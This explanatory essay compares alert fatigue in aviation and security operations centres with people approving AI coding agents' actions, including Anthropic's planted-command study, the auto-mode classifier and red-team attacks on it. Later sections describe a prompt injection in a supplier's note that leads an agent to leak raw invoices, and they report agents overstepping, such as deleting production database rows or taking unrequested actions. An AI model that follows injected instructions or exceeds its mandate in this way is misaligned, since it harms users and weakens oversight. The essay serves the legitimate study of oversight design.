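The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts a fault might cause whenever they assume that pilots will respond immediately and correctly. It also wanted the FAA to develop methods for checking such assumptions. A joint FAA and industry study had already reported in 2002 that nobody had a way to estimate the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

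### A disabled warning at Guam

Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit a hill while approaching Guam in August 1997, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The minimum safe altitude warning system could alert controllers when an aircraft was dangerously low, but the FAA had deliberately inhibited it at Guam. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300* gives "reliability concerns" as the reason.

Friedman-Berg and colleagues later estimated that 91% of these warnings in en-route control were nuisances, or about ten for every useful one. Switching off a system like this spares controllers many needless alerts, but it also removes the useful ones.

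The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the captain's poorly executed approach and to the failure of the first officer and flight engineer to monitor him, and listed the inhibited warning system as a contributing factor. By the NTSB's account, a warning would have helped only if the tower controller had passed it to the crew and the crew had then taken the right action.

### The 2025 Washington collision

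On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) shows that a conflict alert had begun in the control tower about 26 seconds before the collision, with a sound and a flashing label beside each aircraft on the radar display. The tower didn't issue a safety alert to either crew.

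Controllers at the airport heard such alerts often. Five occurred in the 18 minutes before the collision, some long enough to be heard during several radio calls. Controllers reported that they often got alerts for aircraft on diverging paths, or that an alert continued after they had dealt with the conflict. Three calculations could trigger an alert, but it looked and sounded the same regardless of which one triggered it or how serious the conflict was, so controllers had to work out the severity from other information.

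The investigation did not establish that desensitisation to alerts caused the collision, although one would expect people to stop responding to alerts in this sort of setting. Katherine Wilson, who led the investigation's work on controllers' performance, called desensitisation "a concern" in her presentation to the board. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, gives other reasons why the controller may have been slow to recognise the danger. The controller was doing two jobs at once and had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier. The helicopter crew had taken responsibility for keeping clear of the airliner by sight, and the controller expected this to work because it had worked many times before.

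According to Wilson, the tower's supervisor was probably less alert too, after more than two hours in that position without a break. Controllers had mandatory breaks, but supervisors did not.

The NTSB's formal list of causes for the collision includes the tower team's high workload, a helicopter route too close to a runway approach, and the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the airliner. It doesn't include desensitisation. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make conflict alerts reflect how serious a conflict is.

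The pilots got little help from their own alerts. TCAS gave the airliner's crew a traffic advisory, but the aircraft was too low for TCAS to give avoidance instructions. The crew saw the helicopter about a second before impact. The helicopter crew had tablets that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets on these low-level routes, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' audio.

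The NTSB also simulated the accident with a newer collision-avoidance system that could give instructions at lower altitudes, and the risk of collision fell by more than 90%. The NTSB recommended that the FAA evaluate lower altitude limits for these instructions and require them if they proved safe. At both Guam and Washington, a restriction on alerts kept people from getting a warning that might have saved them, a harm that isn't included in a count of nuisance alerts.

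### What a single accident can show

An accident report can show that a particular failure is possible. The 737 MAX flights showed that trained pilots may not promptly correct a fault that sets off several alerts, and one such flight disproves the claim that they always will. Investigators can also trace events in more detail than radar records show. Radar data like the European records would have shown Lion Air flight 610 repeatedly dropping and recovering, but not what the crew were trying to do.

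But we can't learn from accidents how often a failure happens. One of the three 737 MAX crews landed safely, but this doesn't mean that a crew facing the same fault had a one in three chance of doing so. Investigators examined these flights because two of them crashed. If ten other crews had faced the fault and landed safely without anyone investigating, the true share of safe landings would have been 11 out of 13. Similarly, we know that the Washington tower issued no safety alert that night, but not how many other conflicts controllers resolved after an alert.

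The Washington collision therefore doesn't contradict the finding by Wickens and colleagues that false alerts hadn't made controllers less responsive. Their result described average behaviour across en-route facilities, which is consistent with rare failures when a controller has too much to do. To estimate how much protection an overseer provides, we need response rates as well as accident reports. The reports are more useful for deciding what a test of overseers should include, such as simultaneous alerts or a system that resumes after each correction.

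### Why aviation alerts often work

Despite these failures, alerts have made flying safer. In *TCAS RA not followed*, Blajev and Drozdowski say that TCAS reduces the risk of mid-air collisions by a factor of about five, and that better compliance would reduce it further. Several features of aviation help explain why a system that depends on imperfect people can work this well.

Urgent cockpit instructions are rare, so pilots have little reason to tune them out. They also specify what the pilot should do. A TCAS climb instruction calls for 1,500 feet per minute, which is much easier to act on than a warning that something may be wrong. A tower conflict alert leaves the controller to decide whether there is a problem, how serious it is and what to tell the pilots.

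US rules also rank cockpit alerts by urgency. Warnings require immediate action, cautions require immediate awareness and later action, and advisories may require later action. The rules quoted by the NTSB require alerts to help pilots identify the problem and decide what to do, even when several appear together. The 737 MAX accidents showed how hard this is to achieve when one fault triggers alerts in many systems, so the NTSB recommended tools that would direct pilots to the most important action. Claude Code's approval prompts, by contrast, present a routine test and a destructive command in much the same way.

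Airliners have at least two pilots, who can check each other, but their mistakes are not independent, because they see the same instruments, share the same expectations and may defer to each other. If their mistakes were independent and each pilot missed 20% of problems, both would miss only 4%. None of the three Korean Air crew members prevented the accident.

Aviation manufacturers also redesign systems that people struggle to use. Airbus has developed one function that reduces the number of TCAS instructions in congested airspace and another that helps crews follow them. But automation does not always improve the response. In the simulator study by Pritchett and Fleming, an automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the share of time that aircraft complied with instructions to climb through the other aircraft's altitude.

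These improvements depend on organisations acting on what they learn. The FAA removed the nearby section of the helicopter route from its charts within seven weeks of the Washington collision. The NTSB found that the FAA had earlier failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a mid-air collision near the airport.

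## Studies of security analysts and security warnings

Large organisations employ people to watch their computer networks for intruders, usually in a unit called a security operations centre (SOC). Security software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, such as a program contacting an unfamiliar address. A central system collects the alerts, adds records from other computers, links related events and ranks the results. An analyst then decides whether each alert needs further investigation, a step called triage. Most alerts go no further. More experienced colleagues investigate the rest and try to contain any real attacks.

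Triage takes much of an analyst's attention because an alert seldom contains enough information to resolve it. The analyst has to find out what the machine is for, who owns it, what was running on it and whether the activity is normal there, and rarely has much time to do so. In the *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, Crowley (2025) reports that 79% of security operations centers run around the clock and the most common size for a fully staffed team is two to ten people. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, show that one detection tool at one company raised 15,060 alerts in a week.

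The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper, calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each alert. A team of ten, all working eight hours without a break, could spend about one minute on each.

### True alerts about harmless activity

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven security operations centers. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often reported attacks that hadn't happened, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alerts that were false positives, all of which the team still had to look at. Other estimates were much lower. One survey respondent said 50 of every 200 alerts were legitimate.

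Interviewees used "false positive" to mean two different things. One is a false alarm, where the tool reports an event that didn't happen. The other, which one interviewee called a benign trigger, is an alert that correctly matches its rule but was set off by legitimate activity. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alert because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data. The SOC couldn't turn the rule off because the rule also detected real attacks. Analysts attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

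A better detector can remove false alarms, but it can't remove a benign trigger unless it has information about the business. One team investigated a surge in unusual network traffic before learning that colleagues at the next desks had installed a new tool. Another was puzzled when a customer's traffic stopped on a Friday, until someone realised that the customer had a different working week. Similarly, only someone who knows the project can say whether a coding agent should delete a branch.

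The distinction between false positives and benign triggers may help explain why studies disagree about how much of a problem false positives are. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) found that practitioners didn't consider them a major problem. An analyst who counts a benign trigger as a correct detection could say this and still spend most of the day on alerts that turn out to be harmless.

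Employers also affect which alerts analysts report. Some of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees worked for firms that monitor customers' networks, and described pressure to report anything suspicious because a missed attack could bring a fine or make them look incompetent. Other SOCs judge analysts by how many cases they close, which rewards quick dismissals. Two equally skilled analysts could therefore catch quite different shares of attacks.

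People also lose trust in alerts that come without a reason. One interviewee had little respect for commercial tools that came with a one-sentence description and whose logic was secret. Analysts had more confidence in rules they had written themselves for the network they were watching.

These explanations are useful, but they come from a small sample. Most of the security operations centres were in the UK and in the security industry, and senior staff nominated the interviewees. Interviewees may also misremember how often alerts turned out to be real.

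### What researchers have measured

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications and grades the main studies by type of evidence. Only a small subset had tested anything in a working security operations centre. Most of the others used public datasets or simulations. An earlier review by Tariq and colleagues (2025) is organised by how far the tools automate, assist or share analysts' work.

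Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue partly as a fall in an analyst's accuracy since the start of the shift. Turan's model of a tiring reviewer depends on this quantity. But the evidence Ndichu and colleagues cite for such a fall is self-reports from analysts and other practitioners, so nobody can use it to plot how accuracy changes over a shift.

Many of the best-known figures on security alerts come from companies that sell tools for handling them. *6 Key Takeaways from the AI in SOC Survey Report* (Kohgadai, 2025), published by the vendor Prophet Security, reports an average of 960 alerts a day, 40% of which are never investigated, based on a survey of nearly 300 security leaders and practitioners. Even if the respondents' estimates are right, we can't tell how many of the uninvestigated alerts mattered.

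In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115 million alerts that one SOC received over four years. Ndichu and colleagues put the share linked to true attacks at about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Such alerts are about forty times rarer than actionable alarms in the Philadelphia hospital study. At that rate, a SOC with 4,500 alerts a day would get one linked to a true attack roughly every two days.

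*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested whether false alarms make people worse at triage. Two groups classified simulated alerts, of which 50% were false for one group and 86% for the other. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught, but the group with more false alerts had 47% lower median precision (the share of reported attacks that were real) and took 40% longer.

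The lower precision doesn't show that these people judged alerts less well. Suppose someone always catches 80% of real attacks and mistakes 20% of false alerts for attacks. With no change in skill, their precision would fall by about half, from 80% when 50% of alerts are false to 39% when 86% are. The extra time is more interesting, because people who had stopped caring would probably speed up. But 86% is a low proportion of false alerts for a SOC, and a short experiment can't reproduce months on the job.

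In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alerts from their own workplace and asked whether each one indicated a security problem, and why. The employees were right in 83% of cases but hardly ever gave a correct justification. The 83% combines real and false alerts, so it doesn't measure the share of real problems they caught. Some may have known the answer from experience without being able to put it into words, as experts often do. Even so, a supervisor can't rely on an analyst's written reasons to find out whether the analyst checked properly.

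### How analysts ration their attention

Analysts don't give every alert the same care. Soliman, Mikkelesen and Seljåsen, in *Security Operations Centers and the Battle*, interviewed 12 analysts in five security operations centers and found that the analysts deliberately alternate between attentive and inattentive work to get through the day. *Understanding decision making in security operations centres* describes research suggesting that overloaded analysts resort to rules of thumb to process large batches.

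One such rule is to start with the alerts the software labels most severe. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 47% said they used severity ratings to process alerts, and 58% said they used their knowledge of what was normal on the network. Ndichu and colleagues warn that analysts who rely on severity can miss a skilled attacker, who may trigger only minor alerts.

Uetz and colleagues measured how well severity works as a guide, using eight collections of alerts in which the attacks were known. A real alert ranked above a false one 72% of the time on average, where random ordering would give 50%. They then combined severity with four other signs of an attack:

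- Many alerts on one machine within a short time.
- Several different kinds of alert together.
- A kind of alert that is rare on this network.
- Alerts that don't recur at regular intervals, as those from automatic maintenance do.

With all five, the figure rose to 92%. For a SOC with 4,500 alerts a day, this ranking would put about 360 false alerts ahead of a typical real one, compared with about 1,260 when ranking by severity alone. A team of ten that spends ten minutes on each alert can review 480 a day, so it would usually reach the real alert if it ranked by all five, but not if it ranked by severity alone.

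That is a large gain for software that needs no training data and very little computing power. The results varied between collections, though, and most came from test networks. Uetz and colleagues also assumed that every alert takes the same time to review. No analysts took part, so the study did not test whether people would review the shorter list more carefully.

### The Target breach

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. The staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee examined the case in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). They relied on published reports and expert analyses, so they wrote that Target "appears" to have failed to respond to multiple automated warnings from its security software.

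Alahmadi and colleagues, citing a press investigation, report that Target's security operations center (SOC) in Bangalore saw an alert and passed it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The software could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say that turning it off is common, because so many alerts are false that most SOCs don't want software to act on them and disrupt the business.

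Target said afterwards that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it didn't warrant immediate follow-up. If so, people considered the warning and misjudged it, which is a different failure from nobody reading it. Sending the alert to more people wouldn't necessarily have prevented the mistake. Turning off automatic deletion also made the company depend entirely on the team's judgement.

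People often cite the case as an example of alert fatigue, but neither account shows that it was one. Showing this would require knowing how many similar alerts the Minneapolis team had been getting, how many it had dismissed correctly, and whether it had treated such alerts more carefully when they were new.

### Security warnings for ordinary users

Most people meet security warnings without being paid to read them. A browser may warn, for instance, that a site contains malware, or that it can't confirm a site's identity. For *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt used data that the browsers Chrome and Firefox sent back from users' computers, covering more than 25 million warnings. Users went ahead despite the warning at these rates:

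| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware or phishing | About a tenth | About a quarter |
| Site's identity or encryption in doubt | About a third | 70% |

People obeyed most of the malware warnings, so the common belief that everyone clicks through warnings was wrong, at least for these browsers at that time. Responses to the second kind of warning differed between the browsers, which suggests that design matters, although the browsers also had different users.

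As with doctors' overrides, continuing past a warning isn't always a mistake. Many warnings about a site's identity come from legitimate sites that are badly configured, and these warnings resemble benign triggers in a SOC. A user who recognises their employer's internal site may be right to continue. The browser data do not show how many users who continued were harmed.

Habituation is hard to detect in such data, because a person who clicks quickly may remember the warning from an earlier reading. For *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed people repeated warnings in a scanner that measures brain activity through blood flow. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply by the second time someone saw a warning and kept falling with further repetitions. It dropped much less when the warning's appearance changed each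 time.

A weaker visual response doesn't necessarily mean a worse decision, because people don't need to study a familiar sign as closely as a new one. So in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues also measured behaviour. They first scanned participants' brains and tracked their eyes on each day of a working week. Attention to the warnings recovered at least partly overnight but declined over the week, which suggests that rest helps but doesn't fully restore people's response.

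They then ran a three-week field experiment in which people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. People heeded the warnings substantially less as the weeks passed. Compliance fell more slowly among those whose warnings varied in appearance, and it was still high at the end.

This is better evidence of habituation than the hospital records, because the researchers controlled what people saw and followed the same people over time. Varying the warnings' appearance also reduced habituation without reducing the number of warnings, so designers of approval prompts for AI agents could try it. But a new colour or layout doesn't help the reader judge whether a particular request is dangerous, and three weeks is too short to find out whether people also get used to the variation.

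### Language models as the first reader

Machine learning used to be uncommon in SOCs. Only two of the 20 people in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey used it. Boughton and Reid's later survey of 58 security professionals, reported in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, found extensive use of it for triage. In newer tools, a language model reads the alert, gathers evidence and recommends a decision.

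The time savings vary with the task and the person. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which analysts worked 22–26% faster with a language model, and records from working security operations centres in which such help was associated with resolving incidents about 30% faster. But in a security trial, experts were about 26% slower on one response task. Company involvement is a concern here too, and Ndichu and colleagues put a randomised trial of Microsoft's Security Copilot in a separate class for vendor evidence and preprints.

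A model's wrong answers can cancel out the time it saves. Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand and seven and a half with a model's help. If the model is wrong, the analyst notices at the end and starts again by hand, so the task takes 17.5 minutes in total. The model then saves time on average only if it is wrong less than a quarter of the time. An analyst who never notices the errors would seem to save time on every task, so measuring only speed makes careless use look best.

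Tests of accuracy are encouraging but hard to apply to a real SOC. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5, a 2025 model, recognised nearly all the false alerts and most of the real ones in two test sets. One set had 50 real and 50 false alerts, and the other had five real and 30 false. Even a perfect score on five real alerts would be compatible with missing up to 45% of real alerts in the long run.

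*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) reports a larger test, on 1,247 alerts, of AIDA, a system built on the older model GPT-4.1. AIDA left 18.4% of the alerts for investigation, and 99.3% of those it dismissed were harmless. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents. If a SOC could trust these results, its analysts would have about four-fifths fewer alerts to read.

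The 99.3% figure depends heavily on how common attacks were in the test. AIDA dismissed about 1,018 alerts, and about seven of them belonged to attacks. In a SOC where only 1 alert in 10,000 is real, a program that dismissed every alert would score 99.99% and catch no attacks. The catch rate and the number of alerts left for people to read are therefore more useful measures.

Practitioners are cautious about handing over these decisions. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people with experience of language models from 17 organisations. Most valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected them for detecting and analysing attacks. They still wanted to adopt the models, partly because competitors were doing so.

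Participants' main worry also shifted from too many false positives, the usual complaint in SOC work, to people relying too much on the language model and missing attacks. The interviewers had included over-reliance in a list of five risks to discuss, so it isn't surprising that participants mentioned it, but their concern agrees with laboratory research on automation complacency.

If an analyst rereads every alert the model dismisses, the model saves little work, but if nobody rereads them, its misses stay hidden. Checking a random sample works only when misses are fairly common. With AIDA's results, a sample of 100 dismissed alerts would have about an even chance of including at least one of the seven attacks. If only 1 dismissed alert in 10,000 were a real attack, the chance would be 1%.

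### Attacks that nobody finds

All research on human triage in security operations centres (SOCs) has difficulty counting missed attacks. When an analyst dismisses a real attack, the attacker may stay hidden for months, and the organisation may never find out. Missed alarms in hospitals are easier to check, because researchers can watch the video or read the patient's notes to find out whether the patient needed help when a nurse didn't respond.

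A SOC therefore knows how many attacks it caught but not how many it missed. If it caught 20 last year, its catch rate was 80% if it missed five, but only 20% if it missed 80. Its records could look identical in both cases, because analysts file each missed attack as a false positive. These mistakes also make the tools seem less accurate than they are.

Interviews can't fill this gap, because analysts can't report an attack they never noticed. They can explain why they distrust an alert or what makes them hurry, often in more detail than hospital records allow.

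One solution is to plant attacks, so that evaluators know what the analysts should find. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) describes a method that injects synthetic attacks into a SOC's systems and scores the analysts' reports against them, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-rays. The synthetic attacks have to resemble real ones, and they take up analysts' time. A useful estimate also requires quite a few of them. If analysts caught 40 of 50, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points.

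## Experiments and usage data from people supervising AI agents

Anthropic planted dangerous commands in approval prompts to measure how well people review them, and people stopped about one in seven of the commands. It published the results in August 2026, when it announced the new default for Claude Code.

### The planted command

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

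The testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode, the classifier that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A person who backs up the classifier adds safety only on the commands it allows. The testers blocked 6 of those 116 commands, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

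Testers blocked the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people and don't track the same people as they tired. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers got that far, or whether the vendor chose at random when the command appeared.

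Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. If repeated prompts caused the whole decline, eliminating their effect would raise the catch rate in long sessions only from 5% to 17%. We can't tell from the study whether testers who approved a dangerous command didn't read it, didn't understand it, or didn't mind what it did.

### How far the 13.6% figure applies

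The testers may have had good reason not to mind. They weren't working on their own code, and people might approve a deletion in a disposable test environment that they would refuse at work. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so the task should have been easier than ordinary work. To find out which effect is larger, someone would have to repeat the test with programmers working on their own projects.

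The testers' expertise is also unclear. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but as developers in the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in August 2026. Their expertise matters because someone who doesn't know what a command does may approve it even after reading it carefully.

Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so we can't calculate their sensitivity. If they refused 3%, the share of all prompts that ordinary Claude Code users refuse, their sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8 and their criterion (c) about 1.5. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people looking for rare tools had a similar criterion, about 1.4, but a sensitivity of about 3.7. On this rough comparison, the testers were about as reluctant to raise an alarm as the tool searchers, but much worse at telling what they were looking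 for, dangerous commands, from everything else. Clearer prompts might therefore help more than reminders to be careful.

Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when customers use it more. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

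The classifier caught 89% of the planted commands but 83% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, built attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and the miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In another outside evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's models with hidden instructions succeeded when auto mode was on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the models ran with no permission checks, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

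### Approval rates and allow-rules

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. In Anthropic's earlier article on building auto mode, the figure was 93%, so the share of refusals has more than halved. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have improved, or the people and commands that still generate prompts may have changed.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refuses exactly the harmful ones approves 99.9%, and someone who never reads the prompts approves 100%. Real users refuse about 3%, thirty times as many as the first reviewer, presumably because the agent is often doing something unhelpful but not dangerous.

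Users' settings are better evidence that many of them don't want to answer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as one allowing any Python program. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

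*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, which lets commands run without a person checking them, and 31 involved prompts that didn't make clear how the command would affect the user's files. These reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because people don't file a report when a session goes well.

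### Why users reject more plans

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, thirteen times the rate for individual commands. One explanation is that people think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones. A plan usually arrives before the work begins and covers many actions. If this explanation is right, developers should ask people to approve plans and let software check the steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this approach as one way to reduce fatigue. Another way to reduce it is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated area where its commands can do little damage. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut the number of approval prompts by 84%.

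But plans may need changing more often than commands do. Someone who reviewed both equally carefully would still reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands if those were the shares that were unsatisfactory. People may also reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they have caught something harmful. A better test would be to plant a dangerous step in some plans and measure how often people find it.

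An agent also may not follow its plan, even when the plan is sound. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to its later actions. People may also want checks during the work. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, participants in the 48-person experiment in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming only at the end. Most of them were frequent users of language models.

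### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and under auto mode. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

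These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, 63 per 100,000 manual sessions would be seriously harmful, compared with 72 per 100,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking. Auto mode was also optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have been doing different work.

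Manual and auto mode differ in which commands get reviewed, as well as in whether a person or a classifier reviews them. In manual mode, a user's broad allow-rules remain in force, so some of the harmful commands may have run without anyone seeing a prompt. Auto mode sets the broadest rules aside and sends the commands they would have allowed to the classifier. The figures are therefore better evidence of how people use manual mode than of how well they judge the prompts they see.

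### Independent experiments

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans. Its evidence covers only Claude Code, but many users of the other apps are not programmers and have different tasks.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of everyday tasks. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study.

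Several differences could explain the gap. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions, answered only 18 prompts and had no other work to do. Unrequested actions were also common, and some were harmless. Of the people asked about every action, 88% let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which the user might well welcome, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

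For a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and referred the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. Unrequested actions therefore made up seven of this group's ten prompts, compared with seven of 18 for the people who saw everything, yet this group blocked slightly fewer of them (53.9%). This suggests that people don't automatically scrutinize prompts more when they see fewer of them, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

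A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40%. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later, and when asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Perhaps having rules made them feel protected, but Yan compared whole designs and can't say why. Some of this group were also recruited later instead of being randomly assigned.

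The content of a prompt also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, study requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user has to know how the agent made the file to spot the problem.

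Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
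| The same information, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two prompts contained the same facts, and the adjusted difference between them was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Hossain and colleagues therefore can't be sure that organising the facts by consequence reduces unsafe approvals, though it did save time compared with the log.

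Even the best prompt takes about 17 seconds longer to read than the shortest one, which adds nearly five hours of reading per 1,000 requests. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful and the results carried over, the reviewer would catch about 0.3 more harmful requests in that time, or one for every 15 hours of extra reading. A detailed prompt is therefore much better suited to a few risky actions than to every command.

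### What developers report and how reviewers change

Surveys can reach people doing their own work, but they depend on self-reports. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they checked more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is hard to reconcile with how often Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. The difference could arise because people pay more attention when their own files are at risk, or because they overestimate how careful they are.

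In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% did so. Reviewing code doesn't protect against a command that deletes data or exposes a password, because the damage may leave no trace in the code.

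Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu and colleagues found a similar difference after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents. This suggests that telling people about the danger won't be enough. It doesn't show that warnings make people careless, because heavy users might still learn of more incidents and face more prompts in ways the adjustment didn't capture.

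In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed records of 11,429 reviews in which 400 people assessed pull requests written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenth of reviews. Approval of code written by people in the same projects did not rise.

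Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, but acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved, which would also produce more approvals, fewer comments and no change in reviews of human-written code. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which counts against better code as the explanation. But experience and date are hard to separate because each reviewer gains experience as time passes. Independent ratings of the code's quality would be a better test.

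### Watching and interrupting

If approving every action works badly, people could instead let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. Experienced Claude Code users seem to do this, since they use automatic approval more than new users but also interrupt more. The Decoder, a technology news site, took Anthropic's data to mean that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. In a 20-turn session, a new user would interrupt once and an experienced user nearly twice.

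The surveys also suggest that interrupting is common. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% said they watch the output and intervene when needed. However, Wu and colleagues' respondents cited an agent misunderstanding the task as a reason for intervening more often (65%) than an agent's risky or destructive command (34%).

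Interrupting an agent works better for correcting a misunderstanding than for preventing sudden harm. An agent that has misunderstood a task may work in the wrong direction for twenty minutes, which gives the user time to notice, but a command that deletes a database may finish before the user has read it. The usage data therefore support watching agents as a way to keep their work on course, but don't show that watching prevents sudden harm.

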